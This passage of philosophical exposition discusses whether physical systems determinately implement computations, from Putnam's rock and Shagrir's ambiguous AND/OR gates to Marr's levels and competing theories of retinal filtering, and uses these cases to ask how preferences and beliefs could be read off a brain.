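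The calculation shows that no physically possible system can meet the conditions for a complicated automaton by this trick, so a rock with a watch, a camera and a dial attached doesn't implement what a brain implements. Chalmers concluded that if a physically possible system does implement such an automaton, its components really depend on one another in the way the automaton specifies.

### Which states belong together, and which components are separate

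Chalmers didn't think his definition was finished. An impossibly large recording system would still satisfy it, and he thought such a system shouldn't count. He suggested that each of the automaton's transitions should have a uniform causal mechanism, instead of a different mechanism for each of countless cases, but he couldn't say exactly what "uniform" should mean.

This is a version of the grouping problem, the question of which physical states we may join with "or" and treat as one state. Godfrey-Smith illustrates the problem with a bucket of water. Each coin dropped into the bucket leaves the water in a new state and sends out its own pattern of ripples. A device at the surface responds to each pattern by dispensing nothing, a Coke, or a Coke and change. With a suitable device, the bucket behaves exactly like the vending machine, and the right grouping of the water's states gives it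 the vending machine's three states.

Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, proposes a test that the bucket would fail. Two physical states count as the same computational state only if we could exchange them without changing how the system behaves. A vending machine that holds 5 cents on a warm day is physically different from one that holds 5 cents on a cold day, but exchanging these states doesn't change when the Coke comes out. In the bucket, the water after one 5-cent coin and the water after 5, 10 and 5 cents both have to count as "5 cents". If we exchanged them, later coins would produce different ripples, and someone would have to adjust the device at the surface. The test might also help show which patterns of firing in a brain are one state and which are several. But a scientist could use it to learn that two patterns are the same state without knowing whether that state is a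 belief.

The computer scientist Matthias Scheutz (1999) argues in *When Physical Systems Realize Functions* that no account that pairs physical states with computational states can overcome Putnam's theorem as long as it uses the standard notions of computation. He starts instead from a physical theory of the system and asks which functions the system realizes. For an electronic device, that would be circuit theory, which already determines which voltage differences matter. This makes the grouping of physical states far less arbitrary, although someone still has to choose the theory, and circuit theory isn't the only true theory of a computer.

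Sprevak's objections concern the automaton's parts. He points out that we can write the list [2, 1, 1] as a single number, 2² × 3¹ × 5¹ = 60, and recover the list by factorising the number. An automaton with parts is then an automaton without parts in a different notation. In his view, requiring the parts to correspond to *independent* physical components blocks this move, and whether it does depends on what "independent" means.

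Chalmers took it to mean that each component occupies its own region of space. He needed some such condition because otherwise anything that implemented the version without parts would automatically implement the version with parts. But he suspected that his condition was too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory while a program runs. Sprevak adds that a system could store different parts as different frequencies in the same place, as radio stations do. Some early computers stored data as sound pulses that travelled one behind another through a tube of mercury.

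Sprevak also argues that the condition is too weak. If we divide a rock into neighbouring regions, Putnam's argument applies to each region, and we can count whatever crosses the borders as inputs and outputs. The regions together then go through the states of an automaton with parts. But like Putnam's original construction, this reproduces only one run. Sprevak writes that extending it to cover counterfactuals isn't hard, but he doesn't show how, and Chalmers's size calculation is a strong reason to doubt him. His point that nobody has a satisfactory definition of independence is much harder to dismiss. He suggests defining it partly by what the components *represent*. That would be a problem for anyone who hoped to derive the computation from the physical facts and the beliefs from the computation, because they would need to know what the components represented before they could identify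 the computation.

### Whether unused possibilities matter

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Mark Bishop (2002) attacks the counterfactual constraint itself. He imagines a robot that has experiences because it runs the right program. The robot looks at a red square throughout, so its input never changes. At each point where its program could have branched, an engineer deletes a branch that the robot doesn't take. After enough deletions, the program is a single path, which a counter or a rock could reproduce by Putnam's method. If the counterfactual constraint matters, the robot's experience of red must have faded during the deletions. But the engineer removed only branches that the robot never used, and Bishop finds it implausible that this could dim an experience. He concludes that if the robot has experiences, so does every rock.

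Chalmers objected that the final robot is no longer sensitive to its input and behaves like a clockwork toy. Bishop replied that a broken camera cable that always sent "red" would make the original robot just as insensitive, yet that robot would presumably still see red.

Whatever the argument shows about experience, it does little to help someone who wants to find beliefs and desires in a rock. On the most widely held theory, a desire is a disposition to act, which includes what someone would do in situations that don't arise. Suppose an engineer deleted every branch that the woman with the umbrella doesn't take this morning. She would still take the umbrella and leave for work. But she would also have taken it if the sky had been blue, and she would have walked past a bus shelter in a downpour if her umbrella had broken. It would be strange to say that she still wanted to stay dry, so the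 unused branches do matter for desires.

### One brain, several programs

Chalmers concedes that a system can implement more than one automaton. Every system implements an automaton with a single state, and a computer can run several programs at once. He expects a brain to implement many, depending on which part we look at and in how much detail. He thinks this is harmless, because it remains an objective question whether the brain implements any particular one. Oron Shagrir has since argued that a system can implement different *complex* automata at the same time, which is more troubling.

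In *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* (2019), Paul Schweizer keeps Putnam's liberal definition of implementation and agrees that a bucket of water implements whatever program the human mind runs. He denies that this gives the bucket a mind, because he rejects the assumption that implementing the right program is enough for having one. He thinks that a mind is a matter of degree and of many abilities, such as using language and planning, and that a bucket has no such abilities to explain.

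Schweizer says that when scientists want to explain what a brain does, their purposes narrow down the mappings. A mapping has to connect real stimuli to real behaviour, and the steps in between have to follow the causal route through the neurons. His example is the theory that beliefs and desires are sentences in an inner language. If this theory correctly predicted both the next state of someone's neurons and the next sentence they said, it would be excellent. But Schweizer sees no reason to think it would be the only theory to make both predictions correctly. He writes that a brain implements many programs at once and that "none is intrinsic".

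In practice, Schweizer and Chalmers would impose very similar tests on a theory of the brain. Chalmers thinks a theory that fails them is wrong about what the brain implements, while Schweizer thinks it is a bad explanation. Either way, it is hard to defend the most extreme reading of the claim about brains, on which any labelling fits. We can't call the movements of the woman's left thumb her belief about rain, because the thumb doesn't respond to the forecast and moving it doesn't change whether she takes the umbrella.

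The same tests settle a great deal about the neurons. If the scientist treats each neuron as a part, there is a fact about what each one would do next if any group of the others had been silent. People could still disagree about how finely to divide time, or whether to treat synapses as separate parts, but they would be choosing between more and less detailed descriptions of the same organisation.

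Deciding which part is a desire is a separate problem. Suppose a small circuit in the woman's head has three components, each either on or off. G comes on when the sky is grey. H stays on from one day to the next. U comes on one step after G and H are both on, and sends her hand to the cupboard. This is a combinatorial-state automaton with eight possible states, and the scientist can check every transition by switching components on and off.

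One scientist calls G the belief that it is going to rain and H the desire to stay dry. Another agrees about G but calls H the belief that umbrellas keep rain off, and says that the desire to stay dry is built into the way U responds to G and H. When they switch H off, the umbrella stays in the cupboard. The first scientist says the woman no longer minds getting wet, and the second says she no longer thinks an umbrella would help. Their accounts match for all eight states, so no counterfactual about the circuit can decide between them.

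The automaton itself does not include such labels. Sprevak makes a related point about Turing machines, the abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Engineers distinguish the data on the tape from the control states that determine what happens to the data, and a designer can often move work from one to the other. When Chalmers translates a Turing machine into a combinatorial-state automaton, both become entries in one long list and the distinction disappears. The two scientists similarly have to choose whether to put the woman's wish to be dry in a stored state or in the machinery that acts on stored states. We could mark the entries that are desires, but we would first have to know which ones they are.

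The rest of the brain would help decide between the two scientists. If H also made her close the windows and step around puddles, the first scientist would have the better case. If H had no such effects and switched off after an umbrella leaked, most people would side with the second. But that judgment assumes that beliefs respond to evidence and that a desire shows up in many different actions. Someone who didn't share these assumptions could say that H was a fondness for carrying umbrellas, which she lost after one soaking.

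## A logic gate that is both AND and OR

The two scientists disagreed about component H, but they agreed that it was either on or off, so neither had to decide how much activity counted as "on". Real components take a range of values, so someone has to make that decision. The philosopher Oron Shagrir bases an argument on it, using a device far simpler than a brain and far more regular in its behavior than Putnam's rock.

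The logic gate receives two signals, each 0 or 1, and sends out a 0 or a 1. An AND gate sends out 1 only if both inputs are 1. An OR gate sends out 1 if at least one input is 1. The signals are physically voltages, and engineers choose which voltages count as 1.

### Two thresholds

Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes a gate P that works with voltages between 0 and 10. Voltages under 2.5 count as low, those between 2.5 and 5 as middle, and those over 5 as high. P emits a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low voltage if both are low, and a middle voltage otherwise.

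| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 1 means over 5 V | If 1 means over 2.5 V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle | high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle | middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle | low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low | high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
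| low | middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

P is an AND gate with the threshold at 5 volts and an OR gate with the threshold at 2.5 volts. Each reading groups voltages into continuous ranges and uses the same groups for inputs and outputs, so neither relies on a jumble of unrelated states. Both readings also hold for all nine input combinations, including any that never occur, so both satisfy the conditions that Chalmers used against the rock. Shagrir calls this simultaneous implementation. He doesn't claim that every object does it, or that P implements every gate.

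A circuit made only of P gates would change from all AND to all OR as the threshold moved. Shagrir gets a less uniform result by adding a second gate, S, which emits a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low voltage if at least one is low, and a middle voltage otherwise. S is an AND gate at either threshold. Yet when it receives 3 volts on both wires and emits 3 volts, it turns two 0s into a 0 at the higher threshold and two 1s into a 1 at the lower.

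Suppose four gates are connected in the order S-P-S-P and emit 1, 4 or 7 volts. Each gate passes its output to the next, which also receives a new input.

| Gate | Inputs | Output | Threshold at 5 V | Threshold at 2.5 V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 7 V, 4 V | 4 V | 1 AND 0 = 0 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
| P | 4 V, 1 V | 4 V | 0 AND 0 = 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1 |
| S | 4 V, 7 V | 4 V | 0 AND 1 = 0 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
| P | 4 V, 1 V | 4 V | 0 AND 0 = 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1 |

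The chain computes AND-AND-AND-AND with output 0 under one interpretation and AND-OR-AND-OR with output 1 under another. Each interpretation keeps its threshold fixed along the whole chain, as Shagrir agrees it must.

Larger machines can also implement two computations at once. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, combines P with a gate Q, which emits a high voltage if exactly one input is high, a low voltage if both are low, and a middle voltage otherwise. At the upper threshold the pair adds two binary digits, so 1 and 1 give 10, the binary numeral for two. At the lower threshold both gates are OR gates, so 1 and 1 give 11. Shagrir thinks that for any automaton, however complicated, an engineer could build a machine that implements both it and a different automaton with as many gates and as much memory. Such a machine might be expensive, but it would not violate any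 law of nature.

Shagrir argues against the same theory of mind that Putnam and Searle attacked. If that theory is true, someone could build a single machine with two minds. With gates like S, the machine could even have two copies of the same mind in different states, with one seeing a red ball where the other sees a blue one. Chalmers had already allowed that one piece of matter might have two minds. Shagrir finds this harder to accept, partly because the extra mind would be deluded about its surroundings and would make no difference to anything.

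### Swapping 0 and 1

An ordinary gate with only two voltage levels can also be read in two ways. Suppose a gate emits 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means 1, this is an AND gate. If 0 volts means 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the same gate is an OR gate.

Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, distinguish this swap from the change of threshold. Moving P's threshold changes which physical states belong together, since 4 volts is grouped with the low voltages on one reading and with the high voltages on the other. Swapping 0 and 1 keeps the same groups and changes only what they stand for. We could call the first an indeterminacy of grouping and the second an indeterminacy of interpretation.

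Interpretation can also change which arithmetic operation a machine performs. If a machine adds 2 and 3 to get 5, and we let each number x stand for 2^x, the machine has multiplied 4 by 8 to get 32. Slide rules multiply this way. They add lengths, and their markings show the products.

Physical evidence can bear on how to group physical states. If a neuron jumped between two firing rates and never settled in between, that would be a good reason to draw the line in the gap, and a better instrument might reveal a third rate. It is hard to imagine a measurement that would bear on which group to label 0 and which to label 1, because swapping the labels leaves the groups unchanged.

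### The same move with a preference

The sign-flipped reading of the umbrella agent, with every reward negated and the smaller total winning, is the same move as swapping 0 and 1. If we rank 1 above 0, an OR gate returns the larger of its two inputs and an AND gate returns the smaller, so the two cases obey matching equations:

max(a, b) = −min(−a, −b)

a OR b = NOT (NOT a AND NOT b)

In both lines, reversing the stored values cancels out reversing the operation that reads them. Suppose a circuit in the woman's head holds her two totals as voltages and outputs the higher one. The wiring is the same whether a higher voltage means a better option or a worse one.

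But the parallel is exact only for the comparison itself. With a gate, we can extend the swap to what the voltages stand for in the world, and the two readings then agree. An alarm that rings exactly when the front or back door is open is silent exactly when both are closed. The woman, however, takes an umbrella on both readings, so the reversal has to stop somewhere inside her. Wanting to get soaked and always choosing the worst option is different from wanting to stay dry, and a machine that tried to help her would do opposite things depending on which reading it used.

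The other difference makes preferences easier to identify than a gate's function. An assumption of weak rationality can exclude a planner that reliably picks what its owner likes least, because such a planner looks foolish. A reading of a gate can't be excluded this way, because AND is no more sensible than OR.

### An arm with two pressure sensors

Shagrir thinks that a gate in use computes one function and not the other, and that facts outside the gate make it so. Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* describes a hypothetical gate that controls a robotic arm with one pressure sensor on the left of its grasping surface and another on the right. The gate emits a high voltage if either input is high and a low voltage otherwise. An engineer could install it so that touching a sensor produces a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, or so that touching a sensor produces a low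 voltage and a low output moves the arm.

| Left input | Right input | Output | First installation | Second installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | touch on both sides, arm moves | no touch, arm stays still |
| high | low | high | touch on the left, arm moves | touch on the right, arm stays still |
| low | high | high | touch on the right, arm moves | touch on the left, arm stays still |
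| low | low | low | no touch, arm stays still | touch on both sides, arm moves |

The first arm moves if something touches either side, and we would explain this by saying that its gate computes OR. The second moves only if something touches both sides, which we would explain by saying that its gate computes AND. The engineer used the same gate in both arms. Shagrir attributes the difference to the content of the voltages, since a high voltage represents pressure in the first arm and a low voltage represents it in the second.

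This challenged the philosopher Frances Egan's view that the computational structures in a brain are real, but that what they represent is only a gloss. If content determines which function a gate computes, then the computation is partly a gloss too. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan accepts that the function depends on outside facts but says that they are ordinary causal facts about how touching a sensor affects the voltage. Those facts, together with how the gate responds to each voltage, determine the function without any appeal to content.

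Egan seems to be right about this arm. Anyone could trace the wires and find which voltage a touch produces without asking what the voltage represents. They would still have to count touch as 1 and no touch as 0, but reversing that choice throughout is as harmless as redescribing the alarm.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini had already proposed that a gate's causal relations to its surroundings settle what it computes. He thinks we rarely need to look far. In a computer, the keyboard and display may be enough, and in an animal, the sensory receptors and muscle fibres. Shagrir tests this by attaching gate P to an arm. If only a high output moves the arm, Piccinini's method picks AND. But suppose a high output produces a large movement, a middle output a medium one and a low output none. We then have to decide whether a medium movement counts as moving, which is the same problem as deciding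 where to put P's threshold. Looking further out, at which movements reach the apples on a table, may not help, because medium movements might reach the small apples and only large movements the rest.

A cell in the woman's head could raise the same difficulty. Suppose it behaves like P, with one input from the look of the sky and another from the forecast. If both point to rain, it fires strongly and she puts on a raincoat. If only one does, it fires weakly and she puts a folding umbrella in her bag. If only strong firing counts as the belief that it will rain, she needs both signs before she believes it. If weak firing counts too, she needs only one. Her behaviour doesn't settle which reading is right, because it also has three grades (raincoat, umbrella or neither). A reasonable response is that she is more confident on some days than on others, and that it was a mistake to treat the belief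 as either present or absent.

Shagrir's best case for content is one in which content and movement point to different gates. Suppose P's low output means "apple", its middle and high outputs both mean "orange", and the arm moves only on a high output. We need AND to explain the movement but OR to explain how the system sorts fruit, and Shagrir argues that cognitive scientists do treat explanations of such sorting as computational. This is persuasive if the voltages already mean apples and oranges. But it uses content to identify the computation, and someone who hoped to derive a brain's beliefs from its computations needs the reverse. Shagrir accepts this, and says that anyone who wants to explain the mind by computation must separately explain where the content comes from.

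Content might still matter in another way. *From computational indeterminacy to the causal relevance of mental content* (2026) argues from the same indeterminacy that content can make a causal difference even if the computation itself is insensitive to it.

### What the gate is for

Other philosophers try to use biological function instead of content. Biological function, or teleofunction, is what evolution selected a part to do. One of their examples is an imaginary plankton with two light receptors. It drifts if neither receptor receives light, swims upwards if both receive bright light, and swims sideways otherwise. Its visual system therefore has the same table as P.

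If the plankton swims up to the surface in bright light to find food, then only bright light matters, and its visual system computes AND. If any light is a signal to leave a crowd of competitors, then dim light matters as much as bright, and the system computes OR. The plankton moves the same way in both cases. On this view, a scientist should look first inside the animal, then at its immediate surroundings, and consider wider functions only if those facts fit both computations equally well.

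This gives a sensible answer for the arm with three grades of movement. If someone built the arm to lift crates and only a large movement lifts one, P computes AND. But the plankton might have evolved to use its movements both for feeding and for avoiding competitors. Defenders of the view accept that the same system would then perform more than one computation, depending on the context. They also accept that if some of the plankton moved to another sea, where the rest of the body no longer used the signal, the visual system would stop computing even though nothing in it had changed.

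Two brains could match in every neuron and have different evolutionary histories, so even a complete map of a brain would not show the functions its parts evolved to perform. The plankton case also addresses only grouping. It leaves aside the swap of 0 and 1, which corresponds to reversing the sign of a preference. Some philosophers think that function can determine what a state represents, but that needs a separate argument.

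### Whether there is anything to settle

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation without representation*, thinks philosophers should stop looking for something that makes the gate AND rather than OR. The table of voltages is enough to identify the gate, and whether to call it AND or OR depends on how someone uses it. On this view, the two arms contain the same gate doing the same computation, and they behave differently because the engineer connected it differently. Shagrir says a recent paper by Klein takes a similar view.

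This is the simplest answer for the arm, since the voltages and the wiring predict every movement, but it implies that almost no two machines compute the same thing. In Dewhurst's own example, he has to count two adding machines as computationally different because one has two voltage levels and the other has three. He admits that, taken to its extreme, his argument might imply that no two physical systems are equivalent, and he was unsure how to respond. Dimitri Coelho Mollo proposes replacing the volts with letters, which lets machines made of different materials match, but a machine with two levels still can't match one with three.

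Shagrir objects with the example of a batch of sensors that a factory designed to work in the same way. If a few of them turned out to have a third voltage level, we would still say that they all did the same computation. This seems right, and the point matters more for people than for sensors, because no two brains have the same detailed table. If a desire to stay dry were defined by the whole table, no two people could share it.

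Critics have also argued that this view makes 0 and 1 the same digit. If a circuit has one AND gate and one OR gate, exchanging the gates and also the digits leaves its structure unchanged. So if a digit is only its place in the structure, nothing distinguishes 0 from 1. The reply is that the digits are like i and −i, the two square roots of −1. Nothing in their algebra makes one of them the "real" i, but there are still two. A circuit needs two digits, and it doesn't matter which is which.

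This reply is easy to accept for digits. The corresponding claim about a preference is that the circuit in the woman's head has two opposite goals, and that no fact determines which one she wants. Anyone who accepts the reply for gates but rejects it for her needs a reason.

In a related proposal, *Computation in Context* (Curtis-Trudel, 2024) keeps the labels but argues that what a system computes depends on a particular way of regarding it, which the context supplies. A pile of cards can be both one deck and fifty-two cards without contradiction. Likewise, the gate is OR in both arms if we take a high voltage as 1, and AND in both if we take a low voltage as 1. We change the labelling between the two arms because each explanation is easier to follow that way. This fits engineers' practice well, but a machine trying to serve the woman would have to know which labelling to use for her. Knowing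 that each is correct relative to itself wouldn't tell it whether to hand her the umbrella.

Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, reserve the term "indeterminacy" for cases where there is no fact about which of several functions a system computes. A neuroscientist may still have good reasons to choose one. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, in an earlier article with the same title, advise care in naming a function to explain what a neural system does, and they think a single neural structure may serve several cognitive functions. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir are more optimistic. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, they argue that the methods scientists use to choose between physical hypotheses can also give rational grounds for choosing one computational description. If simplicity is one of those methods, it may well favour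 an adder over a pair of OR gates, but it can't settle whether a preference is positive or negative, just as it couldn't for the umbrella agent.

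## Marr's account of the retina

Vision scientists studying the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, have to work out both how its circuits operate and what they achieve for the animal, because no engineer designed them for a known purpose. In *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the brain theorist David Marr argued that studying the cells would answer only the first question. Wiring can explain how a cell comes to respond as it does, but he thought that explaining why the response is useful requires a theory of the problem that vision solves, just as we need aerodynamics to understand the shape of a feather.

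### A cash register on three levels

Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. At the top level, which he called computational theory and most people now call the computational level, we ask what the machine computes and why. It adds prices instead of multiplying them because of what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total shouldn't change with the order of the goods or if the customer pays for them in two separate piles. Returning an item should cancel its price.

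The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm. The register might store prices as decimal or binary numbers, and it might add the rightmost digits first and carry. The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil can follow the same algorithm as a register built from transistors, and two engineers once used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to build a machine that plays noughts and crosses.

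Marr's four rules do not define addition as a matter of algebra alone, although he says it is a theorem that they do. Taking the cube root of the sum of the cubes also satisfies all four, and a register that used it would charge $1.26 for two $1 items. We can exclude it because a shopper who paid for the items separately would hand over $2, and coins add up in the ordinary way. So the register adds partly because of facts about money, which nobody would find by opening it. If the same mechanism counted votes, it would still compute addition, but for a different reason.

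### Where the filtered signal changes sign

Light receptors in the retina send signals through other cells to ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Many ganglion cells respond to the difference between the light at a point and the light around it. Light on a small central spot excites the cell and light on the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the reverse.

We can imitate this on a line of six points, by subtracting from each point's brightness the mean brightness of its two neighbours.

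| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mean of the two neighbours | – | 10 | 15 | 15 | 20 | – |
| Difference | – | 0 | −5 | +5 | 0 | – |

The result is 0 wherever the brightness is even, −5 on the dark side of the step and +5 on the bright side, so the edge lies where the sign changes. *Theory of edge detection* (Marr and Hildreth, 1980) calls such places zero-crossings. Its filter first blurs the image with a bell-shaped function G to remove noise, then applies ∇², which adds up the second derivatives in two perpendicular directions. The subtraction in the table is a crude version of this filter, because it gives minus one half of the second difference at each point: b − (a + c)/2 = −½(a − 2b + c).

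Marr did not think that the mathematics alone made this edge detection. "We have no right to call these edges," he wrote of the zero-crossings, unless we can say why. His justification was that object boundaries usually produce sudden changes in brightness. To show that this depends on our surroundings, Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on computational-level theories*, imagines a world where reflectance changes abruptly across the solid faces of objects. An identical retina would compute the same function there, but its zero-crossings would be a poor guide to where objects end.

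Sign changes are also an imperfect guide to boundaries. Rumana notes in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience* that they miss rounded edges, where brightness changes smoothly, and that glare can produce them. Suppose a spot of glare on a flat table gives brightness values of 10, 10, 30, 10, 10. Subtracting from each of the middle three values the average of its two neighbours gives −10, +20 and −10, so the sign changes twice although there is no boundary.

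In 1974 Marr had instead suggested that the retina's neurons might help us see the true shade of a surface under uneven lighting. Lighting usually changes gradually across a scene, while surfaces change sharply, so removing the gradual changes leaves the differences between surfaces. Our simple filter also removes gradual changes, since it turns a steady gradient of 10, 12, 14, 16 into zeros. By 1982 Marr no longer believed this account.

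### Sending only the surprise

In the same year, Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs explained the comparison with surroundings as predictive coding. Neighbouring points in a natural scene usually have similar brightness, so the mean brightness of a point's neighbours is a reasonable prediction of its own. The cell sends only the error in the prediction. At point 4 in the table, the prediction is 15 and the brightness is 20, so the cell sends +5. Meister (2004) gives the same subtraction in his lecture slides on predictive coding.

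A nerve cell can signal only a limited range of values. If it uses that range for small prediction errors instead of the whole span from shadow to sunlight, noise added further along the nerve will hide less detail. Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs concluded that early vision mainly protects the image from such noise rather than picking out features.

This goal requires the size of each difference, such as whether it is 5 or 3. A later stage that received the differences, and also had the brightness at the two ends of the line, could then work out all six original values. Marr's edge detector needs only the sign of each difference, because it looks for the place where minus turns into plus.

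Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, started from redundancy. English text is redundant because an H often follows a T and a Q almost never does, so the letters carry less information than they could. Images are redundant in a similar way, because pairs of points in them are correlated. If we analyse a natural scene into striped patterns of different widths, stripes twice as fine have, on average, half the amplitude. A filter whose response doubles each time the stripes become twice as fine would make the average amplitudes equal and remove the correlation. This operation is called whitening.

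Photons arrive at random, and the resulting noise is about as strong in fine patterns as in coarse ones. Whitening an image completely would amplify the finest patterns most, so it would mainly amplify noise. In Atick and Redlich's model, the retina therefore whitens only as far as it can while keeping noise out. In good light, this produces a cell that compares a point with its surroundings.

### Where the "why" comes from

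At least four purposes have been proposed for roughly the same filter. Frances Egan's reading of Marr makes this disagreement much less serious. On her reading, the computational level contains only a mathematical function, and the filter belongs to a class of mathematical devices that need not involve light. Everyone could then agree about what the retina computes and differ only over the gloss. *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* adds that the function is itself an idealisation, because it has infinite precision and real cells are noisy.

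Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, think Egan describes the "what" well but leaves out the "why". Filtering and squaring are both mathematical functions, and the formulas alone don't tell us why filtering an image finds edges and squaring it wouldn't. They say we need facts about the environment to explain this. Egan does allow for such facts. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she says the ecological component of a theory explains why an ability succeeds, without treating the cells as representing anything.

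Shagrir himself proposes, in *The Brain as an Input–Output Model of the World* (2018), that the brain's input–output functions mirror relations in the world. His best example may be the system that keeps our eyes steady when our head moves. It receives signals about how fast the eye is turning and produces signals about where the eye should be. Position is the integral of velocity, so researchers concluded that the network integrates.

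Mirroring gives less guidance in the case of the retina. The filter's output mirrors, at least roughly, where surfaces end, and it mirrors exactly how far each point differs from what its neighbours would suggest. Both are relations in the world, so someone has to decide which one matters before mirroring can explain anything. Shagrir and Bechtel largely accept this, because they hold that scientists usually identify the task, at least in outline, before they build a computational theory. By the time Marr wrote, for example, physiologists already knew that cells in the visual cortex respond to oriented lines.

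Rumana finds a circle in Marr's reasoning. Marr inferred the retina's task partly from how its cells respond, then inferred the cells' wiring partly from that task, because nobody at the time had direct evidence that ganglion cells formed the circuit he described. Francken and colleagues found a similar circle in the search for neural mechanisms. Such a circle needn't be vicious if new evidence can correct the inferences. Shagrir and Bechtel give a case from outside neuroscience. For about a hundred years, physiologists tried to explain how animals produce heat. Around 1930 they recognised that heat was a waste product, not the energy that does the animal's work, and turned to explaining how the body makes ATP, the molecule that stores that energy.

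### The retina in dim light

A similar break is possible for the retina, because the proposed goals recommend different filters once the light fades.

If the numbers in the table are counts of photons, as they might be at night, chance alone makes a count of 10 vary by about 3 and a count of 20 by about 4.5 (the square root in each case). Subtracting the neighbours' mean combines the noise of three points, so the −5 and +5 at the step vary randomly by about 4 and 5, and the edge is barely distinguishable from noise. In daylight, with a thousand times as many photons, the same step gives −5,000 and +5,000, with random variation of less than 200.

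At night, adding neighbours works better than subtracting them. Averaging each point with its two neighbours turns the step into 10, 13.3, 16.7, 20 and reduces the random variation at the step to a little over 2. The resulting image is blurred but usable, and it contains no change of sign, so Marr's method would find no edge in it. He could have blurred the image more before filtering, but any version of his filter gives 0 for uniform light, while a cell that averages does not.

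In the 1960s and 1970s, physiologists recorded how well the visual systems of cats and macaques respond to stripes of different widths at different light levels. In bright light, the response is strongest to stripes of medium width and falls off for very coarse ones, as expected if cells subtract their surroundings. As the light dims, the falloff for coarse stripes disappears. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, calculated the best filter for each light level, keeping every other constant the same, and the curves match measurements of human vision well. The theory also implies that the faintest visible contrast hardly depends on the light level for coarse patterns. For fine patterns, it implies that a hundredfold drop in light makes people about ten times less sensitive, and experiments generally find both effects.

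This is good evidence that edge detection doesn't fully explain ganglion cells, though all these measurements are older than the theory that accounts for them. It is weaker evidence for redundancy reduction in particular. In dim light, Atick's predicted curve depends almost entirely on the part of his model that removes noise, and he admits that it isn't clear what principle should determine that part. Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs had also predicted that the inhibiting surround would weaken and spread out in dim light, and they found this in the fly's eye. The dim-light results support the family of theories in which the retina encodes an image efficiently for transmission.

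Colour gives a more specific test. In macaques, the light receptors known as red and green have peak sensitivities only about 30 nanometres apart, so their signals are nearly identical and the difference between them is faint. In goldfish the gap is about 90 nanometres, and the difference is strong. Atick's calculation predicts a different kind of ganglion cell for each case. In goldfish, the cell should compare red with green in both the centre and the surround of its field. In primates, it should mostly take one colour from the centre and the other from the surround. Physiologists find the first kind in goldfish and the second in primates. Atick had to guess how red and green signals correlate in natural scenes, because he lacked measurements. Still, a theory of edges in black-and-white images has no obvious way to explain why the two animals should differ.

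Abbasi-Asl, Pehlevan and colleagues (2016), in *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace*, recorded from 152 ganglion cells in salamander retinas while showing the retinas natural films. The cells' firing rates were less correlated than the films, but significant correlations remained. This is evidence against complete whitening, though Atick never predicted that whitening would be complete. Graham, Chandler and Field (2006), in *Can the theory of “whitening” explain the center-surround properties*, argue that the term "whitening" is used for two different hypotheses. One is that neighbouring cells send uncorrelated signals, and the other is that cells with fields of different sizes respond equally strongly on average. Evidence for one could therefore be mistaken for evidence for both.

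Marr's proposal may also be right about a later stage of vision. *Zero-crossing detectors in primary visual cortex?* reports cells whose receptive fields are arranged much as a zero-crossing detector would require. If so, the retina compresses the image and part of the cortex detects edges in the compressed signal. It would then be a mistake to assume that the retinal filter has a single purpose.

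All these comparisons depend on evolution having come fairly close to the best solution, because the retina's goal is taken to be the one whose best solution looks most like a retina. Someone who doubted this could insist that ganglion cells exist to detect edges and do it badly at night, just as someone could insist that the woman with the umbrella wants to get wet and is bad at it. The assumption is plausible for the retina because animals have needed to see for a very long time, and because the match holds across light levels and species, which would be a strange coincidence if ganglion cells were just poor edge detectors.

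### From cells to choices

In Marr's example of the housefly, the goal also determines what we say the animal assumes. A male housefly chases a small moving speck by turning to keep it in the centre of its view. The chase succeeds if the speck is another fly a few inches away. If the speck is an elephant a hundred yards off, the fly never reaches it because, as Marr puts it, the fly's built-in parameters are for a fly nearby. If the goal is to catch the speck, it makes sense to say that the fly assumes something about distance. If the goal were only to keep the speck in view, the same turns would succeed with the elephant too, and we would have no reason to attribute that assumption to the fly.

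Psychologists apply the same reasoning to human thought. John Anderson named the method rational analysis in 1990. The researcher states the goal of some mental ability, describes the environment in which people use it, assumes as little as possible about the limits of the machinery and derives the best behaviour. If people behave differently, the researcher revises one of these assumptions and tries again. Anderson applied the method to memory, taking its goal to be keeping ready whatever a person is most likely to need soon. Anderson and Lael Schooler then found that the chance of a word appearing in a newspaper's headlines falls with the time since it last appeared, much as human memories fade. Forgetting looks efficient on this account, but it would look like a defect if we took the goal of memory to be an accurate record of one's life.

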